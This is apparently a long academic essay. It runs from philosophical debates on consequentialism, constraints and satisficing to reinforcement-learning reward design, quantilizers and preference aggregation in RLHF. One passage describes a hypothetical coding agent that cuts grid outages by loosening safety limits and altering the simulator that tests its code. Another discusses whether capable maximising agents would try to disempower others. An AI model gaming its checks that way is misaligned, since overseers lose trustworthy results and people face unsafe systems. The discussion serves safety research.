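While Griffin questions the step from the good to the right, Foot (1985), in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, questions the starting point. She asks why utilitarianism keeps its hold even on people who reject its conclusions. Her answer, which Scheffler (1985) quotes in a reply, is that people are drawn to the "rather simple thought" that nobody can be right to choose a worse outcome over a better one. Anyone who refuses to kill one person to save five then seems to be choosing a worse world on purpose.

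Foot responded by asking what "a better state of affairs" means. Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with her, explains that she wanted to return the phrase to its everyday use, in describing what a benevolent person should want. A benevolent surgeon wants sick people to recover, and so wants five patients to live rather than die. But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice forbids the surgeon to kill a healthy visitor for the organs that would save them. On Foot's view, benevolence operates within the limits that justice sets, and outside benevolence "better state of affairs" has no clear moral sense. She therefore rejects the idea of a ranking, prior to justice, on which the killing leads to the better outcome and the surgeon who refuses to kill has preferred the worse one.

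Foot noted that Aristotle made no use of the goodness of total states of affairs, and neither did Rawls in his account of justice. She suggested that we might consider other theories more fairly if we grew used to finding "simply a blank" where consequentialists put the best outcome.

Scheffler takes her to be saying that a ban on killing isn't paradoxical in a moral theory built around the virtues, and asks whether this defence needs the virtues. It probably doesn't, because someone who believes in rights but has no theory of virtue could leave the same blank.

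The lack of a ranking of outcomes is harder to accept when nobody is choosing between them. An earthquake that kills a thousand people seems worse than one that kills ten. Foot can explain this, because a benevolent person would hope for the smaller earthquake. But then the consequentialist can rank outcomes by the order in which an impartially benevolent person would hope for them. Foot's stronger point is that nothing in this ranking shows that it should govern what we do when justice is also at stake. Sidgwick had needed a separate requirement to aim at the general good, which Foot in effect declined to accept.

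### Two meanings of "what's best"

Even people who agree with Foot may feel that it must always be at least permissible to do what is best. Hurley (2017), in *Why Consequentialism’s “Compelling Idea” Is Not*, argues that this thought is ambiguous:

- *The Outcome Idea*: it is always permissible to do what brings about the best outcome.
- *The Action Idea*: it is always permissible to do what it is best to do, meaning the act that the best reasons support.

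Hurley thinks only the Action Idea is obvious. It would be very odd to tell someone that they shouldn't have done something but had conclusive reasons to do it. But the Action Idea leaves open what the reasons are. Suppose that if Mary lies to John, two other people who would have told equally damaging lies will somehow tell the truth. One lie may be a better outcome than two, so on the Outcome Idea Mary may lie. Someone who accepts only the Action Idea can say that telling John the truth is the best thing for Mary to do, because she is responsible for her own lies in a way that she isn't for other people's.

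The ambiguity may also explain why Moore found it obvious that "it would have been better not to do it" is equivalent to "it ought not to have been done". The equivalence is plausible if "better" describes the act, but Moore needed it to describe the outcome.

Hurley concludes that critics of consequentialism don't start with a burden of proof, though he doesn't claim to have refuted consequentialism here. As he says in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, a consequentialist can accept the Action Idea and add that all reasons for action come from the value of outcomes. That addition is a substantial claim and needs an argument. In *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, Hurley gives examples that count against it. For example, a friend has reasons to be there for a friend that don't seem to be reasons to increase the amount of friendship in the world.

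### Promoting respect and honouring it

Consequentialists can reply that friendship and respect are themselves good. The question is then whether to promote respect, whoever shows it, or to honour it in one's own dealings. Griffin borrows this contrast from Pettit and prefers it to the more common contrast between aims that are the same for everyone and aims that differ from person to person. "Do no murder" applies to everyone, although for Griffin it means "Griffin, do no murder" and for Parfit "Parfit, do no murder". Griffin thinks what matters is where such rules get their authority. If they get it from promoting the good, anyone who finds a more efficient way to promote the good has a case for breaking them. If they don't, efficiency alone doesn't challenge them, though enough good might still outweigh them.

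Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, describes a case where the two responses conflict. Unless Franz murders an innocent stranger, Hans and Jens will each murder one. If respect for persons is a good to promote, Franz should commit the murder because one murder is better than two, but if he should honour respect, he must not.

Pettit favours promoting respect over honouring it, since he thinks a demand to honour it gives each agent a private aim. He also defines consequences broadly, to include what an act amounts to in its circumstances, such as breaking a promise, and what it gives others through the attitude behind it. If I act out of respect for you, that respect is one of the results. Pettit can therefore count the disrespect in Franz's murder against it. But Hans and Jens would each show just as much disrespect, so together they would show more than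 Franz.

Hurley argues that consequentialists can't simply borrow the Kantian idea of respect, on which each person has a claim against every other not to be treated as a mere means. He grants that an outcome in which fewer people suffer such treatment is better. But the claim itself limits what anyone may do for the sake of better outcomes, so accepting it as it stands means rejecting the view that Franz should do whatever has the best results. Hurley admits that this biases the argument against consequentialism, and says that this is his point. A consequentialist can still value people not being used without believing that they hold such claims, but this is a thinner value than the Kantian one.

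### A ranking for each person

A consequentialist who wants to forbid Franz's murder can try changing the ranking. Philosophers call this *consequentialising*. As James Dreier describes it, we take whatever features of an act matter morally under a theory and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, a broken promise counts as so bad that no amount of good can make up for it.

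In Franz's case, it isn't enough to make murder worse than other deaths, because there are murders on both sides. Suppose that an ordinary murder has a value of −10, and that we try several ways of counting:

| Way of counting | Franz murders one person | Hans and Jens murder one each | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every murder counts −10 | −10 | −20 | Franz murders |
| Franz's murders count −30 for everyone | −30 | −20 | Franz refrains |
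| Relative to Franz: his own count −30, others' −10 | −30 | −20 | Franz refrains |
| Relative to Hans: his own count −30, others' −10 | −10 | −40 | Franz murders |

The second way gives the desired verdict on Franz but treats him as a special case, though nothing about him justifies this. As Schroeder points out, if Hans and Jens could stop Franz from murdering only by each committing a murder, they would now have to do it, since −20 is better than −30.

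The solution is to give each person their own ranking, in which their own murders count for more. Franz must not murder to stop Hans and Jens from murdering, and Hans must not murder to stop Franz and Jens. The weight given to one's own murders also determines how strict the ban is. If Franz's own murder counts as −30 in his ranking, he would have to murder one person to prevent four murders. A stricter theory needs a larger penalty.

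The rankings also need to refer to time. Suppose Franz knows he will murder two people next year unless he murders one today. If each of his murders counts −30, he should kill today, because −30 is better than −60. To forbid this, his ranking today must give extra weight only to a murder committed today. Hurley notes that Jennie Louise, another defender of the method, proposed relativising to time for this reason.

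The results fit many people's moral beliefs, but the rankings are peculiar. Hans's ranking puts a murder by Franz above the alternative. Hans should therefore prefer that Franz commit it, and an uninvolved bystander, for whom every murder counts −10, should prefer the same, even though Franz must refuse. Defenders of constraints may accept this, since many of them already think that fewer murders would be better from an outsider's point of view.

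### What does "better relative to Franz" mean?

Schroeder's main objection is that the theory's "better" can mean neither "better *for* Franz" nor "better overall". The first reading fails because keeping a promise or protecting a child may leave a person much worse off, and the theory must still rank that outcome first for them. The second fails because two murders are worse overall than one. Schroeder suspects that "good-relative-to" is only a technical term for whatever ranking gives the theory the right verdicts.

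He invents a rival theory called Agent-Relative Orangeology, on which everyone ought to bring about the most of what is "orange-relative-to" them. If "orange-relative-to" and "good-relative-to" both just stand for a ranking that yields the correct verdicts, the two theories are the same. Since nobody finds Orangeology compelling, the other theory sounds compelling only because people hear the ordinary word "good" in it. The idea that it must be permissible to do what is best therefore doesn't support a theory that has replaced "best" with something else. Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, had already made a related objection to Douglas Portmore, who thought that relative rankings could accommodate both constraints and this idea.

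Sen offered what may be the best case for an ordinary understanding of relative value. He asked why Desdemona's death should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband, lover and killer, as from that of someone not involved. Most of us feel that Othello should regard it differently. But this may be because he murdered her and bears the guilt. If so, we understand his special relation to the outcome through the wrongness of his act.

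Others dispute whether constraints require agent-relative value. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that a consequentialist theory can use agent-neutral value and still be logically consistent with constraints. By contrast, *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* denies that such constraints can fit any theory that grounds all reasons for action in value.

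### Kantian consequentialists

Portmore has since defended a theory that openly begins with respect. Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, calls it "Kantsequentialism", after Immanuel Kant's principle that we must treat persons as ends in themselves and never merely as means. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An act is right if and because no alternative has an outcome that ranks higher.
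2. Persons are ends in themselves, and agents owe them respect.
3. An agent therefore ought to rank the outcome of not using anyone as a mere means above the outcome of doing so.
4. So it is right not to use people as mere means, ultimately because agents owe them respect.

On this view, you must not murder one person even to stop the mafia from murdering five. Critics may object that a theory that includes step 2 can't be consequentialist. Portmore answers by distinguishing what makes an act right from what ultimately explains its rightness. The theologian William Paley held that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills people to maximise utility because God is perfectly good. God's goodness is the deeper explanation, but in Paley's theory God's will is still what makes acts right. In the same way, Portmore says, the ranking can make acts right even if respect explains the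 ranking.

This is a reasonable defence of the label. A commenter on Portmore's article accepted it, but described the theory as "unusually perched upon a nonconsequentialist theory of respect". The theory is a form of impure consequentialism in which respect comes in before the ranking of outcomes.

The philosopher David Cummiskey also starts from Kant but arrives at maximising. In *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law* (1989), he first tries to show that Kant never ruled this out. Kant held that the moral worth of an act done from duty doesn't depend on its results. In his example, a sympathetic person helps others because it is pleasant, and a philanthropist without such feelings helps because it is a duty. Kant thought that only the philanthropist's act has moral worth. But both aim to help, so Cummiskey infers that Kant was distinguishing motives and that duty could still consist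 in promoting the good. On his reading, Kant's real target was a sophisticated egoism based on pleasure.

That only leaves room for a Kantian form of consequentialism, such as the one Cummiskey argued for in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996). If all rational beings have equal and unconditional value, then an agent who takes this value seriously has a reason to protect as many of them as possible. Franz may therefore have to kill. Sacrificing one to save two doesn't deny that the one has this value, because the agent acts for the sake of others who have it equally.

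Many Kantians reply that the dignity of persons determines how to treat each person and isn't a quantity to preserve. Two people don't have twice as much of it in any sense that would justify killing a third. Cummiskey and Portmore thus reach opposite conclusions about Franz from the premise that persons are ends in themselves, much as Taurek and Parfit disagreed about the drug although each claimed to treat six people equally. Cummiskey's consequentialism is also impure, since his agents promote the general good out of a duty that rests on the status of persons.

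### Theories that no single ranking can copy

If every moral theory could be rewritten as consequentialism, the claim that the right depends on the good would rule out no moral theory. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some can't be rewritten this way. He lets consequentialists define "the good" as whatever people ought to maximise, and requires only that there be a single ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, an act is right if and only if no available world ranks above its outcome. Theories with a separate ranking for each person don't qualify, because they give each agent a different thing to maximise rather than describing one good.

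Satisficing fails too. The rule that 80 per cent of the best available total is enough gives these verdicts in two choices:

| Choice | Available totals | Cut-off | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120, 100 | 80 |
| Second | 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

In the first choice, 100 is right and 80 is wrong, so the ranking must place 100 above 80. In the second choice, both are right, so the ranking must place them level, and no single ranking can meet both requirements. This rule is still consequentialist under Vallentyne's conditions, because he takes the value of outcomes as given and then asks which acts are permissible, whereas Brown works backwards from the permissible acts to a ranking.

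Brown's definition also explains why denying that we should maximise the good sounds paradoxical. If "the good" means "what we ought to maximise", the denial contradicts itself. Satisficers and believers in constraints should therefore say that the good, in this sense, does not exist, a position close to Foot's blank.

Moore explained duty as producing the most good. Brown's consequentialist reverses this and explains the good as what we have a duty to maximise. Brown denies that this makes the theory a tautology, since it might turn out that there is no one thing we ought to maximise, just as chemists found that there is no phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly release. Brown is right about this, but the definition doesn't help someone decide whether Franz should commit the murder, because they have to answer that question before they can know the ranking.

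### Which comes first, the ranking or the duty?

One attraction of deriving the right from the good, as S. Andrew Schroeder (2010) explains in *You Don’t Have to Do What’s Best!*, is that once we have justified our claims about what is good, claims about duty need essentially no further justification. A relative ranking loses this advantage if we decide first that Franz must not murder and then choose −30 to match. Hurley calls a ranking of this sort "an explanatory fifth wheel". He adds that the rewriting also works in reverse, because we can treat whatever a consequentialist values in outcomes as a reason that makes acts better or worse. Being able to rewrite one theory in the other's terms therefore doesn't support either.

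A pure consequentialist can still include respect in the good. Railton counts it among several goods that are valuable in a non-moral sense, alongside happiness, knowledge and beauty, so it doesn't depend on any prior duty. But it is agent-neutral, so one murder ranks as better than two. To forbid Franz's murder, the consequentialist needs his own ranking to differ from everyone else's, and a pure consequentialist has to explain the difference without appealing to a duty.

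They might try to do this through preferences. Parents rightly care more about their own child's death than about a stranger's, and perhaps Franz should similarly care more about committing a murder than about failing to prevent two. But this preference seems to depend on the killing being wrong. If Franz could save two people only by shooting their attacker, most people would think that he may do so and needn't feel the same horror at his own part in it. A defender could answer that the victim's innocence makes the difference. But the people whom Hans and Jens would murder are innocent too, and it is hard to say why innocence should weigh more in Franz's own choice unless he owes his victim something. Griffin's question about what is "due" then applies to what Franz owes.

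## What it assumes to tell a machine to maximise one number (2016–2026)

Philosophers can keep debating which linking rule to accept, but engineers who use reinforcement learning start with maximising built in. In this method, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward is a number that the designers define.

### The reward and the rule

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set out the standard formulation, which goes like this:

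1. The environment is in some state, and the agent (the AI system) takes an action. This leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action.
2. A reward function gives a number for each combination of state and action. Researchers call such a reward *Markovian*, because it depends on the present situation and not on what happened earlier.
3. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, possibly at random.
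4. The value of a policy is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
5. The agent adopts the policy with the highest value.

Steps 1 to 4 measure how good each policy is, and step 5 is a linking rule. An engineer could keep the measure and change the rule, for instance by accepting any policy above a threshold. The measure also contains a moral assumption. If the reward stands for someone's well-being and γ is 0.9, 10 units ten steps from now count as only about 3.5, although Sidgwick held that a later moment matters no less than the present one.

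Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, concludes that a reinforcement learner is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian because both choose acts by how much of some good will follow, but this overstates the likeness. A chess program's reward is for winning, not for anyone's pleasure, and the sum in step 4 adds rewards across moments rather than people. Sen divided utilitarianism into act consequentialism, welfarism and sum-ranking. Reinforcement learning assumes something like the first, and whoever writes the reward decides whether to include the other two.

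*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) questions the "simple thesis" that engineers can first solve the technical problem of making AI systems follow values and then load whichever values they like. It suggests that reinforcement learning will probably be easier to combine with moral theories that also maximise something over time than with satisficing theories, and that rights may be harder still to accommodate.

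Rights are hard to encode in a reward, as lying shows. Suppose the designers subtract 10 units for every lie, and the agent must either lie now or have to tell two lies at the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, lying now loses 10 units and waiting loses 18, so the agent lies now. A bigger penalty doesn't change the choice, because it raises both losses in proportion. As with murders in Franz's ranking, the penalty keeps lies to a minimum without forbidding them. Engineers can impose constraints separately, but Gabriel notes that they must then specify the constraints completely in advance, and that the trained system tends to respect them only approximately.

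### Eckersley's case against a complete ranking

A year before Gabriel, Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, had attacked the measure and not the rule. He argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as software that allocates doctors' time, should not have an objective function in the strict sense, because such a function ranks every outcome against every other. His evidence came from theorems in population ethics, many of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of the simplest concerns populations like these, where a life at 100 is excellent and lives at 1, 2 or 3 are barely worth living:

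| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| A | A million people at 100 |
| B | The same million at 101, and a vast number of others at 1 |
| C | As many people as in B, all at 2 |
| D | As many people as in C, all at 3 |

B seems at least as good as A, because the original million are better off and the added lives are worth living. If the added group is large enough, C seems at least as good as B, because it is perfectly equal and nearly everyone gains. D is better than C for everybody, so D must be better than A. But most people also believe that some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, and if A is such a population, D can't be better. Every complete ranking violates one of these four judgements, whether engineers write it by hand or a system learns it from human feedback.

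Eckersley proposed leaving some comparisons open. At least two of the four must then be open, because any three judgements together contradict the fourth. Alternatively, a system could assign probabilities to which outcome is better. At least one of the four judgements fails in every complete ranking, so their probabilities of failure add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a probability of failure of a quarter or more. For a cycle of *n* judgements, this lower bound is 1/*n*.

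The theorem is a problem for satisficers too, if they rank outcomes completely. It is not a problem for utilitarians who accept that enough lives barely worth living outweigh a million excellent ones, because they reject one of the judgements. Eckersley thought it irresponsible to build such a disputed answer into a machine. But assigning probabilities to rival rankings doesn't by itself avoid doing so. An agent could turn each ranking into scores, average them by probability and maximise the average. The average is again one complete ranking, so it violates one of the judgements outright. Eckersley's uncertainty makes a difference only if the agent also decides in another way, for instance by asking people when no act is clearly ahead. He discusses several such rules and finds none ideal.

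Engineers mostly kept designing machines to maximise a single number. Skalse and Abate observed five years later that most methods for learning a reward from data still assume one Markovian reward function. Some researchers tried to make agents maximise less, and others studied which goals a reward can express.

### Capping the value

An obvious way to make a satisficer is to stop the number from rising. If value has a cap of 15, then P (10, 9 and 2) and Q (7, 6 and 5), with totals of 21 and 18, both count as 15, and a maximiser may choose either. This works as long as the results are certain. Now suppose that each option may fail and yield nothing, and that Z uses up enormous resources that the measure leaves out:

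| Option | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected value | Expected value with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0.90 | 18 | 13.5 |
| Y | 15 | 0.99 | 14.85 | 14.85 |
| Z | 15 | 0.999 | 14.985 | 14.985 |

The cap makes a maximiser pick Z instead of X, accepting any unmeasured loss to gain an extra 0.135 units. It changes what counts as good but not the rule to maximise it, so the agent still optimises, now for certainty.

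Eckersley mentions a similar worry of Nick Bostrom's, about a system that has to make exactly a million paperclips and can never be sure it has counted correctly. He suggests rounding the probability of success, or applying a small penalty for extra actions and resources. Y and Z tie when rounded to one decimal place. Subtracting 0.2 for Z's resources puts Y ahead, but the designers must already have thought of those resources, in which case they could have included them in the first place.

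A real satisficer might permit any option with an expected capped value of at least 13. That permits X, Y and Z, so the agent no longer has to choose Z but still may. A moral theory can reasonably end with a list of permissible acts, but a program has to pick one, and the safety of the system depends on how it picks.

### Quantilizers and aspirations

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed choosing actions with a "quantilizer", which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one, ranks the actions by expected utility, and chooses at random from the top tenth, or some other share. With the top tenth, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm from relying on the system is at most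 ten times the expected harm from relying on that distribution.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why this might help. A text generator has three possible replies to a question. Its score gives 60 per cent weight to how acceptable the reply really is and 40 per cent to an irrelevant feature:

| Reply | How often it occurs | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Score |
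|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A maximiser always gives the third reply, which is the least acceptable. The score still looks useful because the higher-scoring of the two common replies is also the more acceptable. Sampling without selection gives an average acceptability of 0.74. A quantilizer sampling from the top half reaches 0.88, and one sampling from the top tenth gets 0.80. One sampling from the top fiftieth always gives the third reply and gets 0.40.

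Using the top half would be best here, but the designers can't tell that from the score. *MONA* (2025) lists the difficulty of assessing what is "good enough" as the method's shortcoming. MIRI's summary adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of base distribution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect satisficers or quantilizers to be cost-effective, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where stronger optimisation would do no harm.

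A quantilizer also fails Vallentyne's tests for a consequentialist rule. It will treat two choices differently if people usually act differently in them, even when both offer options of the same value. It will also never select an excellent act that nobody would perform. It avoids unusual acts as a precaution, not for a moral reason, because a flawed measure of the good is most likely to be wrong about them.

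In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) replace the single number with several. The user specifies a set of acceptable totals, such as ten apples or oranges altogether for at most €1 each. The agent uses a model of its environment to work out which expected totals it can still reach, chooses an action that keeps them within the set, and adjusts its target after seeing what happens. The guarantee covers only expected totals, so an agent that tossed a coin between buying twenty apples for €20 and buying nothing would meet the request, if the shop allowed it. Dima and colleagues use the remaining freedom in choosing actions to apply further safety criteria, which is sensible, but those criteria need their own justification.

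*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) stays closer to the philosophers' satisficing. Its agent sets a minimum for each of its values and accepts only results that meet every minimum. If it requires 1 for privacy and 2 for law enforcement, a result that scores 2 for privacy and 1 for law enforcement fails. The scores are not added together, so no increase in privacy could make up for the shortfall in law enforcement. Wyner and colleagues leave for future work how the agent should choose between two acceptable actions.

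### Fairness and the coin

Satisficing changes the rule for choosing acts, but fairness can conflict with the measure itself. Suppose a system can give Diamond's medicine to person 1, give it to person 2, or do each with probability ½. If the first two acts earn total rewards of *a* and *b*, randomising earns (*a* + *b*)/2 on average. No odds can raise that average above both *a* and *b*, so no reward function can make the system strictly prefer randomising to both of the other acts. At best, *a* equals *b* and the system is indifferent.

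Designers can avoid this by making the toss part of the state, which is how Diamond's supporters answered Harsanyi. A system that flips an actual coin could earn 1.1 for handing over the medicine after a fair toss and 1 for handing it over without one. The reward then no longer depends only on who gets the medicine. Randomising internally doesn't help if the state keeps no record of it, because the final act looks the same whether or not chance selected it.

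Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, determine exactly which goals a reward can capture. They take a goal to be a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Such preferences fit a Markovian reward if and only if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth about time. The fifth requires that putting the same step *t* in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by some factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on the step. The value *u* of a history then obeys

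u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where *r* is the reward. The four older conditions guarantee a utility for each whole history, but calculating the reward for a step might require remembering everything that came before. If γ(t) is to be 1 throughout, so that rewards simply add up, preferences must meet a stricter additivity condition, which *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) proposed.

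A strict preference for the coin toss violates independence, and so can a constraint. Suppose the rule is to do as much good as possible while keeping expected harm at 1 or less. Act A does 5 units of good and no harm, while act B does 10 units of good and 2 of harm. B exceeds the limit, so A is preferable. But if each act has only a 50% chance of happening, and nothing happens otherwise, B's expected harm falls to 1, which is within the limit. Its expected good is 5, against 2.5 for A, so B becomes preferable. Completeness also excludes some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts that all goals are reward maximisation must reject goals with incomparable parts. No reward function can represent the view of an official who holds that P and Q are incomparable.

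### One reward for several people

Skalse and Abate consider designers who have several reward functions, say one for each person affected, and a rule that uses them to rank policies. They prove that if any single Markovian reward gives the same ranking in that environment, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too, a result they compare to Harsanyi's theorem. Maximin, which here ranks policies by the expected reward of the worst-off person, therefore can't be captured by a single Markovian reward unless the same person is worst off, or tied for worst off, under every policy.

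The choice between P, Q and R (4, 4 and 4) is an exception of that kind. The third person is never better off than the others, so a reward based only on the third person's well-being ranks Q first, then R, then P, as maximin does. But if we add a fourth option, S, with well-being of 2, 9 and 10, a coin toss between P and S gives the three people expected levels of 6, 9 and 6. Applied to these expected levels, maximin puts the toss first, above both P and S. No weighted sum can do that, for the same reason as in the medicine case.

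Concern for the worst-off person in the *final* outcome is easier to express as a reward, because the toss always leaves somebody with 2. A system could receive a reward at the end equal to the lowest level anyone ended up with, provided the state keeps a record of how everyone has fared. So part of the difficulty is only a lack of memory. More memory doesn't help with a preference for fair expected shares, because an average can't be larger than both of the numbers averaged.

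The priority view also needs a reward that takes the past into account, because on that view a meal matters more to someone whose life has gone badly so far. A Markovian reward can't do this, since it depends only on the present. By Skalse and Abate's second theorem, if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions alike, the total of one is a constant plus a positive multiple of the total of the other. At such discount factors, therefore, no Markovian reward has totals equal to the logarithm of another's. This counts against a claim by David Silver and colleagues, quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), that a single reward can represent risk-averse utilities. The theorem doesn't apply to a cap at 15, because the cap creates ties and so changes the ranking.

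All this depends on what it means to express a goal. Skalse and Abate mostly require the reward to order every policy correctly, since real systems rarely find the best one. If the reward only has to make one fixed policy come out best, it is trivial to write, because it can give 1 whenever the agent does what that policy prescribes. But the designers then have to know the right act in every state already, so the reward adds nothing, like the rankings that Hurley called a fifth wheel. Between these extremes, a designer might want to specify a set of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that no reward function can express some tasks of this sort, and gives efficient algorithms for identifying them.

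### When a capable agent maximises an approximate good

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a case in which a reward *can* express what people value, but nobody manages to write it down exactly. The designer has a true reward that depends only on outcomes. The agent receives a fixed proxy for that reward, learns how its environment works and maximises the proxy's expected value.

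They call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold set between two levels. The higher level is the result from an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and does little harm. The lower level is the result from an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises an arbitrary objective, which may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. In their example, a coding agent for an energy grid has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator that tests its code.

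The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D/p

Here *p* is the largest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed at. D grows with the gap between the safety threshold and the value of maximising an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01 and *p* is one in a billion, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A human choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the designer would need more than two billion such choices. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far larger, since describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and a safe plan might need billions of alternatives.

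These figures illustrate the formula, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next, but human values aren't independent in this way. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain just as large. Maximising therefore seems very dangerous if human values have little structure for a system to learn, though how much structure they have is still an open question. The results don't cover an objective that the designers keep correcting while the agent works, a case Marklund and colleagues recommend studying.

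Their third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns weaker agents. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some degree of optimisation with which the agent does better than an uninformed one. Engineers can limit optimisation by keeping a system close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early, but the theorem doesn't identify the right degree.

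None of this counts against consequentialism as a standard of right action. The designer's true reward is itself a ranking of outcomes, and the weaker optimiser does better on that ranking. A consequentialist designer may therefore have to build a machine that does not itself maximise the good.

### Do capable systems have to maximise?

A system might become a maximiser even if its designers try to avoid it. Some AI safety researchers argue that capable systems will come to maximise expected utility because any other preferences leave them open to exploitation. Someone who prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. According to this argument, if training removes such losses, it will leave only systems that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

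This argument is persuasive about cycles but much less so about completeness. A system that ranks outcomes only when everyone would agree has no preference between P and Q, so it might swap P for Q, and then Q for a version of P in which each person has one unit less. Everybody would then be worse off than at the start. But the system can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. The threat of exploitation therefore doesn't require it to rank P against Q, though training might fill in the ranking for some other reason.

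Even a successful argument that a consistent system must maximise something would prove less than it seems to, because every fixed policy maximises some reward. A program that only recites the alphabet, for example, perfectly maximises alphabet recitation. People worry about a system that pursues some open-ended quantity in the wider world, and consistency alone doesn't tell us whether training produces one.

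Eckersley conjectured that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. He proved neither claim, and the second is doubtful, because money and computing power might serve every objective an uncertain agent considers possible. Marklund and colleagues are more cautious about existing systems, which developers often stop training early and then deploy with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly optimising anything when people use it, and Marklund and colleagues leave open under what conditions it is safe.

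## Equal weight in AI systems trained on many people's preferences (2022–2026)

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so the developers of language models estimate a reward from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. These people often disagree, so a single reward model must combine their conflicting preferences in some way.

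### Ten raters and two answers

Developers usually assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, set it out, the probability that someone picks answer A over answer B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where *r* is an answer's reward. Equal rewards give each answer a 50 per cent chance. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

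Suppose ten raters are choosing between two answers, A and B. Six of them would each be better off by 1 unit with A, and the other four would each be better off by 5 units with B. Each rater picks the answer that is better for them.

| | Six raters | Four raters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 6 for A | 4 for B | A |
| Benefits | 1 each from A, 6 in total | 5 each from B, 20 in total | B |

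A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour. A model that maximises this reward gives everybody A.

Both rows treat the raters as equals, the first by giving each person one vote and the second by giving each unit of benefit the same weight whoever receives it. Kymlicka's equal-consideration utilitarian and Eggleston's Respecter understand equality in the second way. An engineer who pools the votes has therefore taken a side in the dispute about equal respect, probably without meaning to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this the "hidden ballot in the loss function".

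Collecting more votes wouldn't reveal the larger total. If the four raters each gained only 1 unit from B, they would vote the same way, but A would have the larger total, by 6 to 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. Even someone who thinks, as Harsanyi did, that one person's gain can be compared with another's needs more information than the votes contain.

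Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American federal aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gain slightly, while poorer students miss information they need to work out how to afford college.

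### The voting rule inside the reward

With more than two answers, the fitted reward follows a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which ranks answers by how often each one wins on average against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds if developers sample pairs of answers evenly.

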